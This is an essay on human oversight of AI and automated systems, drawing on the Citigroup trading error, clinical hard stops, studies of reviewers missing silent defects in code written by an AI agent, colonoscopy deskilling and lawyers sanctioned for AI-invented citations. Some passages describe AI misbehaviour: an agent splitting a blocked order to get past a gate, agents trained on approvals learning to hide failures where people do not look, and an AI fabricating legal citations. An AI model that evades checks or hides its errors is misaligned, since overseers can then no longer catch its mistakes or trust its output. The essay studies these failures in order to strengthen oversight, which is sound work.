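The algorithm was spreading the sales over the rest of the day, which limited how much it sold in the first minutes. At 09:07 the trader noticed an unexpected position while checking another system, and cancelled the order at 09:10 after several attempts. Neither of the two monitoring teams had alerted the trader. A European share index fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA later fined the firm £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority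 fined it £33.9 million.

### What the Citigroup case shows about gates

The bank had no hard block in London on the total value of a basket. Its New York desk had used one since May 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error. The FCA concluded that such a block in London would have cancelled every order in the basket.

The blocks that London did have were far too loose for the trade. The intended basket averaged about $166,000 per stock, so the $2 billion limit was about 12,000 times the average order. Citigroup lowered the limit to $250 million three days later and added a $4 billion limit for whole baskets the following week.

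The new limits would still allow smaller mistakes. If a trader typed one extra zero, the $58 million basket would become $580 million, well below the hard limit for baskets. A bank can't forbid every $580 million basket without stopping legitimate trades, so a soft block has to catch an error of that size. This makes it more important that the warning shows clearly what is wrong. One warning that gave the total and the usual size of such trades would have been more useful than the 711 the trader received.

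The hard blocks also removed the largest orders and let the others continue. But if 58 orders in a basket are impossibly large, the rest are probably wrong too. A better rule would have held the whole basket as soon as one order crossed a hard limit. Likewise, if the clinic's AI proposes 50 prescriptions and the software blocks ten of them for dangerous doses, the other 40 shouldn't go to the pharmacy until someone has found out what went wrong.

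A gate sometimes can't carry out its check, as with the warning that showed no total. The order system treated the missing value as one more soft warning. It could have held the basket until the data returned, though this would have delayed some sound trades. A clinic faces the same choice when its software can't load a patient's medication list. If the software lets the prescription through, the gate doesn't protect the patients whose other medicines nobody can check.

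These weaknesses would let through a bad order from an AI as easily as one from a trader, because the limits apply to the order regardless of who wrote it. We can't tell from the case how often an AI would make such a mistake, or whether people would check its orders more carefully than their own.

Citigroup had earlier signs that its warnings weren't working. In August 2020, its internal auditors found that managers in the region weren't monitoring whether traders had good reasons for overriding soft blocks. That November, a trader on the same desk closed a warning about price limits that turned out to describe a real problem. The trader indicated that the warning often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits. Frequent warnings of this kind readily lead to habituation.

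Hard controls can weaken too. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Staff raised the threshold from 5 to 15 per cent during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody reviewed it until after the 2022 error.

The Prudential Regulation Authority describes another control that stopped working altogether. In January 2021, Citigroup's engineers switched off some checks that another system already performed, and a software bug also disabled a control against duplicate orders. In May, the firm's system began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second for one stock, and it generated more than a million before staff stopped it. The exchange noticed the problem, but the bank's own monitoring teams didn't, because a disabled control produces no alerts. The only way to find a missing control before an accident is to submit an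 order it should block and check whether the order gets through.

### A near-hard stop on warfarin and an antibiotic

In a randomised trial published in 2010, Strom and colleagues tested a "nearly hard stop" on orders that combined warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes serious bleeding more likely in patients taking warfarin. This was a much stronger barrier than an alert that made clinicians give a reason, which the same team later found had no clear benefit. The trial randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two academic hospitals in Philadelphia to the nearly hard stop or to the hospitals' usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened.

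According to Penn Medicine, the hospitals' parent organisation, the near-hard stop blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. If the clinician could do this without anyone else's agreement, the stop was technically a soft block, though a very demanding one.

A response counted as desired if the clinician went ten minutes without reordering the drug that had triggered the alert. This happened after 57.2 per cent of the near-hard stops (111 of 194) and 13.5 per cent of the alerts in the control group (20 of 148). After adjustment, the odds of an undesired response with the near-hard stop were 0.12 times those in the control group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33), which is a large effect even at the upper end of the interval.

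The ten-minute measure may exaggerate the difference. If a pharmacist had phoned the doctor an hour later and persuaded her to change the order, the trial would still have recorded a failure. The trial also counted orders rather than cases of bleeding, so the number of patients the block protected is unknown.

The trial began in August 2006 and ended early, after about six months, because the near-hard stop had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately, two with the antibiotic and two with warfarin. Penn Medicine reports that none of them came to harm. The hospitals then dropped the near-hard stop and relied on a pharmacist's call whenever a doctor ordered both drugs.

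If clinicians in the near-hard-stop group had responded like the control group, they would have given the desired response to about 26 of their 194 alerts instead of 111. So the block probably changed about 85 more orders. It also delayed treatment for four patients, or roughly one for every 21 of those orders. Whether the block did more good than harm depends on how many of the 85 patients would have bled without it, which can't be determined from the trial. The reviewers who stopped the trial knew about the harms but could only estimate the benefit.

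The same ethics board had at first rejected the study because it thought the block would so obviously work that withholding it from the control group would be unethical. The board was right that the block would change prescribing, but it hadn't foreseen that some patients would need the combination urgently. Strom said that about 300 patients a year at the hospitals received both drugs, sometimes for a good reason, such as having HIV.

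In the clinic example, a near-hard stop would probably have prevented the bad prescription. The AI overlooked the warfarin, the patient could take a different antibiotic, and the doctor had no particular reason to insist on this one. But the next patient on warfarin might have an infection that only this antibiotic treats well, and the AI might order it on a Friday evening. If only a pharmacist can lift the block and the pharmacist is away until Monday, the patient goes without treatment all weekend. The clinic can keep the block and avoid that delay by naming someone who can lift it out of hours and making sure a held order alerts the doctor instead of waiting unseen in the AI's queue.

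### Benefits, delays and workarounds

Powers and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of hard stops in health records. Some studies measured what clinicians did, such as whether they ordered a recommended test, and others measured patients' health. For each kind of measure, between 79 and 88 per cent of the studies found an improvement. Hard stops worked better than soft ones in three of the four studies that compared them.

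These percentages count studies with any improvement, so they don't show how large the benefits were. Hospitals may also be more likely to publish a study of an alert that worked. There is even less evidence on harm, since no study compared how often patients were harmed under hard and soft stops. Measuring harm matters because Strom's trial would have looked like a clear success if it had measured only prescribing.

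People also look for ways round a hard stop. Three of the ten studies that examined users' experience found that users accepted the stops poorly. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* describes what happened in each:

- One hospital required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy before they could complete a note. They avoided the template that contained the requirement, and the hospital got no more of the information than before.
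- In another study, the researchers suspected that users were entering false data to stay below the threshold that triggered the stop.
- When a hospital made a pain assessment compulsory, many clinicians took the fastest route through it, even if this produced inaccurate or contradictory records.

False data can be worse than an open override. By overriding a warning, the doctor at least leaves a record that she prescribed the drug despite the risk. If she instead enters a false clotting result to release the order, the next doctor may rely on it.

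An AI agent may work around a rule without intending to evade it. If the prescribing software rejects a seven-day antibiotic order, the agent may try to complete its task by ordering three days and then four. A gate that checks each order separately would miss this, much as Citigroup's limits on single stocks missed the size of the basket. A rule based on the outcome, such as "no interacting antibiotic for a patient on warfarin", is harder to get around than one based on the form of the order.

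Having fewer hard stops seems to help clinicians accept them. In one study in the review, the researchers thought that clinicians had accepted the hard stops because they were rare. Researchers who reported good acceptance also credited hospitals for involving clinicians in the design and responding quickly to complaints.

### Gates in the wrong place

A checkpoint can stop the wrong person, or the right person at the wrong time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert that told doctors to verify which medicines a patient had been taking at home. Pharmacists had to do their part first, so doctors who opened the record too early got an alert they couldn't yet resolve. A similar alert sometimes appeared to outpatient clinicians who had only opened a hospital patient's record.

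The alerts in these examples interrupted people without necessarily blocking them. A hard block in the same place would be worse, because it would stop someone who could not fix the problem. In the clinic, a block when the AI drafts a prescription would interrupt the doctor over drafts she was going to change anyway. A block at the pharmacy counter would catch the bad order, but only after the patient had travelled there. Holding the order just before it goes to the pharmacy avoids both problems, because the text is final and nobody has acted on it.

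Badly placed checkpoints can remain in use for years. Staff interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* said their organisation considered an alert successful if it functioned as designed and gave accurate information, regardless of how often clinicians accepted it or what happened to patients. The near-hard stop on warfarin would have met that standard on the day the trial ended. The organisation was reluctant to add alerts because it already had too many, but it changed or retired few existing ones.

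### A second person who always approves

When a second person can lift a block, the block protects people only if that person sometimes refuses. Suppose the AI proposes 20 dangerous prescriptions, and the doctor catches 12 and approves eight. If a pharmacist then checks those eight independently and also catches 60 per cent, about three get through. If he approves them because the doctor has already signed them, all eight get through, and his approval adds only a delay and a second name to the record. Adding him may even make patients less safe if the doctor checks less carefully because she expects him to find her mistakes.

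Organisations often add a second approver for their most serious decisions, and EU law requires two people to verify certain biometric matches. But a second approver who sees only cases that a colleague has already approved will probably catch a smaller share of the errors than the first, because most of those cases will be sound and refusing one means telling the colleague they were wrong. She would have a better chance of catching errors if the software showed her the patient's medicines and the proposed order before it showed her the doctor's decision. She also needs enough time to examine each case and a manager who will support her when a refusal holds up the work.

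## Telling real engagement from nominal approval

A pharmacist who accepts the doctor's decision without checking it leaves the same name and time on the approval as one who checks every order. An organisation that relies on such approvals needs a way to tell whether the approver checked the work.

The clinic's doctor is present if the AI's order appears on her screen while she is at her desk. She is active if she does something with it, such as scrolling, correcting a greeting or pressing yes. She evaluates it if she checks the drug against the patient's other medications. She can change the outcome if her refusal stops the order.

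A reviewer can be present and active without evaluating the work or having the power to change the outcome. If ProPublica's account is right, Cigna's doctors signed denials by the thousand but had no time to evaluate the claims. Some physicians in Biro's simulation edited a faulty reply but left the fault in. Software can easily record presence and activity, but evaluation happens mostly in the reviewer's head, and her power to change the outcome depends on how the organisation treats her refusals.

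### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can do this reliably only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
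- Self-control: she can choose any of the actions open to her and carry it out. An exhausted person may lack self-control, and so may someone whose job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to do the job properly. A racist who oversees a university's admissions software, and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly, fails this condition.

In their view, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also has the right intentions. Competence isn't on the list because it matters by helping a person meet the other conditions. For example, a doctor who knows pharmacology has better epistemic access.

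The framework rests on conceptual argument, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that Sterz and colleagues do not empirically validate a universal test. They also leave open how much knowledge or power is enough, since this varies with the job. The four conditions describe what a person is in a position to do, so a doctor who normally meets them all may still approve an order without checking it at the end of a long day. This makes the conditions more useful for explaining why an arrangement can't work than for proving that a particular approval was real.

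### A reviewer who cannot refuse

Suppose the clinic asks a nurse to read every prescription that the AI prepares. She checks each patient's medication list, notices warfarin on one of them and types "dangerous interaction, do not send" in the comment field. The software sends the order anyway, because comments don't block orders and nobody reads them until the following week.

The nurse has the facts, the self-control and the right intentions, but no causal power over this order. Sterz and colleagues would call her a mere observer. Even if she has read everything and presses "approve" on an order she finds safe, her approval is nominal, because nothing she concluded could have led to a refusal. More training or a clearer screen wouldn't give her the power to refuse.

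Giving her a "reject" button may not help either. If a manager releases every order she rejects, Sterz and colleagues would call the button a pseudo-option because it only seems to influence the system. They distinguish this from a real but unattractive option. If her rejection stops the order but she then has to write a report and explain the delay, she has causal power and a reason not to use it. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after overriding a system may leave a bad output alone because they don't expect to be able to justify the override.

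A reviewer can also affect the outcome through someone else. If the pharmacist reads the nurse's comments and acts on them before handing out any tablets, the nurse can protect the patient without any authority over the software. The clinic can check this by having her reject a harmless test order and seeing whether it still reaches the pharmacy. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly advises companies to judge a gate by the record of what the system did rather than by the policy document, since a queue of items awaiting review doesn't show that the reviewer can stop any of them.

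Formal authority may still not be enough. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes a person's capacity to intervene (which includes permission, skill and willingness) from whether intervening is feasible at that moment. A doctor may have the authority to reject an antibiotic on a Friday evening, but if nobody can prescribe another one before Monday, rejecting it may be as dangerous as approving it.

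Lacking power may also make people feel that they know less. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. These results reflect feelings rather than measured knowledge, but a nurse who feels this way has little reason to keep opening medication lists.

### Thirty-six programmers and code that looked fine

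The opposite case, in which people have full power to change the outcome but don't notice that they should, is easier to study in a laboratory. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code. In two it wrote code with a silent defect, an error that the automatic tests didn't catch. In the other two the code failed the tests, and a comment explained the problem. Participants could read, edit and run everything, and were warned in the instructions that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code.

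Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39 per cent. Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants readily identified the visible failures but give no percentage. A percentage would mean little anyway, because participants couldn't hand in a task until the tests passed, so the tests had already caught the error for them. The correct code contained nothing to detect, and the paper doesn't report how often people "repaired" it by mistake.

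The 39 per cent is an average over very different errors. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from members' total charges but ignored them. Nine of 12 participants fixed this. In another, the code merged classes that followed each other without a break, and only one of 12 fixed the error. Average confidence was similar for the two tasks, at 4.5 and 4.1 out of 5.

Confidence was just as uninformative about individual attempts. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 attempts where the defect remained. After the third task they saw how their first solutions had done, but their average confidence in the tasks with silent defects barely fell, from 4.17 to 4.09.

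Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish perceived oversight (how carefully and successfully people think they checked), behavioural oversight (the checking that others can observe) and effective oversight (whether they found and fixed the error). Sterz and colleagues use "effective" for a person's capacity rather than a result, so a programmer could meet all of their conditions and still miss a defect.

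The distinction is useful because nearly everybody did some checking. The table follows the 71 attempts from one step to the next.

| What the participant did | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Completed a task with a silent defect | 71 |
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
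| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted check of this kind. The biggest loss came from checks that were too general, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its own code. In the billing task, a participant could test a cancelled charge, see the right answer and learn nothing about refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the total should have been zero. Five times, participants got a result that revealed a defect but didn't understand it.

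Skill in the task mattered more than experience with AI. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than those who rarely did.

The tasks were short and had no consequences outside the laboratory, and one participant said he would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. The overall detection rate is therefore weak evidence of how often professional developers would catch errors in their own products. The finding that people can check, feel confident and still miss the error depends less on the setting, since most of Biro's physicians also trusted the drafts they had failed to correct.

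### What approval rates, time, edits and overrides can show

The approval rate is the easiest measure to collect and probably the easiest to misread. Suppose the AI proposes 1,000 prescriptions, ten of which are dangerous. The table compares four invented reviewers.

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Dangerous orders approved |
|---|---|---|
| Catches every dangerous order and refuses nothing else | 99% | 0 |
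| Catches half of them and refuses nothing else | 99.5% | 5 |
| Approves everything unread | 100% | 10 |
| Refuses every hundredth order unread | 99% | About 10 |

The best reviewer can have the same approval rate as one who refuses orders at random. If *p* is the share of orders that are bad, *d* the share of bad orders that the reviewer refuses and *f* the share of good orders that she refuses, her approval rate is 1 − *pd* − (1 − *p*)*f*. The clinic knows this rate but not *p*, *d* or *f*, so a high rate can't by itself show that approvals are nominal. The high approval rate for Claude Code's prompts, for example, would be right if the few actions that users refuse were the only ones they should refuse.

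The clinic can interpret a doctor's approval rate once it knows how many of the AI's orders are bad. If independent pharmacists recheck a random sample and find that 5 per cent are dangerous, a doctor who approves 99 per cent of 1,000 orders must have let at least 40 dangerous ones through. A long unbroken run of approvals also suggests that the doctor is missing dangerous orders. When 1 per cent of orders are dangerous, there is a 37 per cent chance that 100 orders include none, but only a 5 per cent chance that 300 orders include none.

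Time per item can reveal the worst cases, such as the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on each claim. A long time is only weak evidence of engagement, since a doctor can open an order and then answer the phone. In the programming study, participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time was probably spent fixing the defect after they found it.

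Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't grow as the work becomes more complex. Both are reasonable grounds for a closer look, but reviewers also get faster with practice, as when a doctor learns where to find the medication list.

Editing is a poor measure of engagement because people edit for taste. Typing speed, deletions and cursor movement are no better, since they didn't distinguish the programmers who fixed a silent defect from those who missed it. Those who fixed it spent more of their time not typing (62 per cent, compared with 43 per cent). They may have been reading or thinking, and software that rewards activity could count them as idle.

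The override rate is the share of the AI's outputs that a person rejects or changes. When the person can only approve or reject, it is 100 per cent minus the approval rate and has the same weaknesses. Overrides can also do harm. Sterz and colleagues note that people who trust a system too little override accurate outputs, and that people in badly designed jobs may do so to feel needed. If the clinic told its doctors to override 5 per cent of orders, they could meet the target by refusing good ones. A falling rate may mean either that the doctor has stopped objecting or that the AI has improved. To interpret overrides, someone has to find out later which ones were right.

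Mitchell and colleagues propose measuring whether a reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise, which comes closer to measuring evaluation. Opening the medication list for a patient on warfarin is at least relevant, but it is still only an act, like the programmers' general checks. If managers start counting how often doctors open the list, doctors can open it without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this problem, known as Goodhart's law, in which a measure loses its value once people aim for it. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use for other purposes.

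### What seeded errors add, and where they mislead

Seeding the queue with errors gives the clinic a known number of bad items, which the approval rate alone doesn't provide. Suppose the clinic slips 20 dangerous orders for fictional patients into the doctor's queue over several months, and she refuses 12. Her detection rate on those orders is 60 per cent, regardless of how many real orders were dangerous. This estimate is rough, because her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent. The clinic would need more than 90 seeded orders to estimate it to within ten percentage points.

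The result also depends on which errors the clinic seeds, since a doctor who catches every wrong dose may still overlook missing questions. In the programming study, the detection rate would have been 75 per cent with only the refund error and 8 per cent with only the merged classes. Ideally the seeded errors would resemble the AI's real ones, but the clinic knows least about the real errors that its reviewers have missed.

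Seeding can change the behaviour it measures. Adding 20 dangerous orders to 1,000 that already contain ten triples the number of dangerous orders, and people tend to notice errors more when they are more common. Knowing about the test may have a similar effect. The programmers fixed 28 per cent of silent defects in the first round of tasks and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing their results. One said the results made him suspect a trap. They were about as likely to do extra checks in both rounds, but their checks in the second round more often led them to the defect. The feedback may have taught them to check better or to expect hidden errors in this study.

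The greater alertness would be a benefit if it lasted, but the study gives some reason to doubt that it does. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 attempts when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is at most weak evidence that a single success can restore a person's trust.

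A test that uses only errors can't show whether the doctor wrongly rejects correct orders, so the clinic should also seed unusual orders that are correct, such as a high dose with a good reason behind it. The clinic needs a reliable way to remove any dangerous seeded order that the doctor approves before it reaches a patient. The test also takes doctors' time away from real patients.

Seeding errors can test whether reviewers have the power to stop an order, as well as whether they are paying attention. If the clinic processes the doctor's refusal of a seeded order as usual, it learns whether refusing an order stops it. The nurse whose comments nobody reads would notice every seeded order, but they would all still go to the pharmacy. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a different task or retraining. People have less reason to hunt for the seeded orders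 and neglect the rest if a miss doesn't count against them.

### Thinking first, deciding less and changing tasks

If people accept an AI's answer because they saw it before forming their own, a natural remedy is to have them answer first. For example, a doctor reads a patient's message, records which drug she would prescribe, and only then sees the AI's choice. This is one form of cognitive forcing, a step that makes people think about a case before they can accept the AI's answer. Other forms make people wait for the answer or ask them a question, such as what evidence would change their mind.

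Experiments give these steps some support. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case for a while before their final decision seems to partly counter anchoring, but also makes them accept the system less. Mitchell and colleagues also note that users may dislike designs that reduce overreliance. This could matter a lot in a working clinic, because doctors who dislike a step will look for a way around it. They could type the first drug that comes to mind just to reveal the AI's answer.

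Judging first can also use up all the time the AI saves. If the doctor needs three minutes to decide a case herself and one minute to check the AI's order, doing both takes four minutes, which is longer than working without the AI. If she judges first in a random tenth of cases, the average is 1.3 minutes. She isn't protected from anchoring in the other nine-tenths, but the clinic can regularly compare her unaided judgement with the AI's. It also has a record of what she thought before she saw the AI's answer, which may matter to jurors if a patient sues.

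Requiring more effort from overseers seems to achieve little if it doesn't make them think more. In the trial where clinicians had to answer a warfarin alert, they ordered the drugs about as often as before. Sterz and colleagues report that training overseers and showing them how confident the AI is have had inconsistent benefits across studies.

Giving each person fewer decisions might plausibly help them catch more errors, but there is little direct evidence that it does. At the company He and colleagues studied, reviewers didn't write more comments when their load doubled, but nobody reduced the load to see whether they caught more errors. Adding reviewers costs money, and if the clinic instead lets software decide which orders a person sees, it depends on the software to pick the right ones.

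Conformal prediction is one method for making that selection. The system gives a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. If the set has one answer, the system goes ahead, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. Sterz and colleagues cite research showing that, in certain tasks, people and systems together decide more accurately when the person can choose only from the set. At 95 per cent, however, up to 50 sets in every 1,000 may leave out the correct answer, and some of those may contain a single wrong answer, which no person would see.

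Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks, shifts and rotation, either between different tasks or between work with and without AI. Short sessions make sense because attention fades quickly on a long watch. They cite research to support their proposals but didn't test them. Rotation also has drawbacks, because a doctor who takes over a queue halfway through the day has to learn what has already happened.

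### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Most of these remedies assume a capable person who needs help to pay attention. Mitchell and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's point about lost practice, arguing that a person who only reads and approves an AI agent's output gradually loses the attention, critical judgement and skill in the underlying task that she needs to oversee it.

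Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they don't claim to have measured it. Developers may train or evaluate agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may come to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which makes careful checking even less likely. An agent that could predict what people fail to inspect might even hide its failures there.

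Their paper answers three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks her to authorise actions in a plan already under way, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The second objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. They reply that explanations can be wrong or anchor users' judgement, and that users seldom study them closely. The third is that well-aligned AI (AI that reliably does what people intend) will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on users' preferences may reward the fluent, agreeable answers that weaken scrutiny.

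The argument combines two kinds of decline that need different remedies. Fatigue builds up within hours, and rest should relieve much of it. Loss of skill would develop over months, and a night's rest would not restore a doctor's skill. Much of the evidence for skill loss is self-reported. For example, a participant in Dissanayake's interviews felt that her coding skills were getting rusty. The programming study gives a small reason to doubt that skills decline, since frequent users of agents were no worse at fixing silent defects, but with 36 participants it could easily have missed a difference.

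### Skill loss in colonoscopy

The best-known measurement of skill after the use of AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera. They look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after (145 of 648).

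After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were 0.69 times as high as before (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill in this way.

However, the study compared two periods without randomisation, and other things changed between them besides the use of AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. The doctors may have seen different patients or worked faster, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest, a pattern that chance variation alone would tend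 to produce.

The examinations with AI give another reason for caution. In the later period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, also below the 28.4 per cent they had found before they had any AI. If they had only searched badly when the AI was switched off, the rate with AI should not have fallen. A change in the patients or the pace of work could have lowered both later rates, as could a real loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for. The difference between 25.3 and 28.4 per cent could also be due to chance.

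Even if the AI caused the decline, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. These doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience and are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when working without it. That would be a change in attention and habit, which might reverse more quickly than a loss of knowledge.

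In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway before they had AI, while they had it and after it was removed. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
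| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in Poland, so the Norwegian result doesn't rule out a substantial loss.

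The two studies also addressed different questions, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any harm may fade once the AI is gone. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so they may have relied on it too little for its removal to affect them.

Other research is more reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues describe a study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection rates without AI held steady after AI was introduced. That study ran for three years, so improvement with practice may have hidden a loss of skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who learned with AI performed better in later colonoscopies, but the study followed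 only six doctors.

In the Polish study, the AI was on or off according to the date, so the doctors were already rotating between assisted and unassisted work, and nearly half of their later examinations were without AI. If the AI did cause the decline, regular unassisted practice wasn't enough to prevent it.

Mitchell and colleagues are most concerned about whether an overseer can notice when the AI is wrong, but none of these studies measured that. They tested how well doctors find growths without AI. The two abilities are probably related, since the better programmers fixed more silent defects. To test directly whether oversight degrades the overseer, researchers could randomly assign some doctors to handle a share of their cases without AI, and give all the doctors comparable seeded errors over a year or more. If oversight does degrade the overseer, detection rates should fall over time,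 and if unassisted practice protects people, the rates should fall less among the doctors who get it.

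## What the named owner answers for

Suppose the clinic's doctor approves the antibiotic, the pharmacy hands it out, and the patient on warfarin ends up in hospital with serious bleeding. Her family asks who is responsible. That question can mean four things:

- Who caused the harm? The AI chose the drug, the doctor approved it, the pharmacist handed it over, and the clinic's managers had decided to let an AI prepare prescriptions.
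- Who has to explain what happened? The doctor does, because she is the named owner. She has to say what she knew, what she checked and why she approved the order.
- Who deserves blame? This depends on what each person could reasonably have done. If a manager gave the doctor ten seconds per order and a screen without the medication list, he may deserve more blame than she does.
- Who has to pay? It may be the clinic or an insurer, even if the doctor made the mistake.

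Wilkins (2019) draws on a similar distinction in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, a thesis on people working with automation. In the thesis, responsibility is an obligation that exists in advance, and accountability is a readiness to explain one's actions to others.

Naming an owner settles only who has to explain. People easily assume that person is also at fault, and much of the dispute over named owners is about that inference. An AI can be responsible only as a cause. It can produce an explanation, but it has no licence to lose or money to pay with.

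### Author, authoriser, supervisor, gatekeeper

What the owner has to explain depends on how she and the AI divided the work.

| Pattern | The owner answers as | What she answers for | What stays with the workflow's designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft-and-review | Author | Everything in the text she releases, and what it leaves out | How many drafts she gets, and whether she can check them against the sources |
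| Propose-and-confirm | Authoriser | Saying yes to the action as the prompt described it | What the prompt showed or hid, and how often it appeared |
| Monitor-and-respond | Supervisor | Watching during her shift, and stepping in once she could have known | Harm that happens before anyone could react |
| Gate-and-block | Gatekeeper | What she lets through, and what she holds up without good reason | Where the gate stands, what it checks and whether it works |

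An author can't excuse a false sentence by saying that someone else wrote it, because she could have changed any word before sending it. An authoriser has a better excuse. If the prompt read "clean up temporary files" and the command deleted patient records, she didn't agree to what happened. Most of the fault lies with whoever designed the prompt, though she would still have to explain why she didn't ask which files.

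The designer's share of the blame is usually largest under monitor-and-respond. It isn't fair to blame the doctor for orders that went out before she could react, because whoever let the AI act without asking accepted that risk.

This person should be named too. The clinic could record that its medical director let the AI prepare prescriptions, decided how many orders each doctor would review and tested whether a refusal stops an order. Without that record, the doctor is the only individual anyone can question. An organisation can also answer as a whole, as Citigroup did when regulators fined it.

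### The argument for one name

The usual case for naming an owner is that it makes the work safer. It runs in four steps:

1. A named person expects that she will have to answer for the work.
2. Because she expects this, she takes more care.
3. Because she takes more care, she catches more of the AI's errors.
4. Because she catches more errors, the work does less harm.

Any of the steps can fail while the others work. Cigna's doctors signed their denials, for example, but the company expected so few patients to appeal that a doctor had little reason to expect questions about any particular claim.

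### Lawyers who signed invented citations

Lawyers have reason to expect questions about their court filings. A lawyer signs each filing and answers for it, an opponent reads it looking for mistakes, and a judge can punish the lawyer. Even so, many lawyers have filed briefs citing cases that an AI made up.

*AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) is a public list of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. According to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, the list had reached 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. Of the American cases, 885 involve people representing themselves and 587 involve a lawyer. Only 116 of those 587 led to a professional sanction, and where a lawyer's case involved a payment, the median was $3,000.

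Courts treat the lawyer as the author of an AI-drafted filing. In May 2026 a Louisiana judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course. The lawyer's clerk had caught invented quotations in a first draft written by Claude, an AI. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that he told the court he had believed the AI's output was accurate.

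Courts also punish a failure to explain an error, separately from the error itself. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) covers a New York lawyer who told the court that she manually checks her citations against legal databases. The court called her claim to have done so in this case "obviously false", because a check would have exposed the fake citations at once. It also noted that she never said where they came from, and ordered her to pay $2,500. In another case, a federal appeals court wrote that it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if the lawyer had been more forthcoming.

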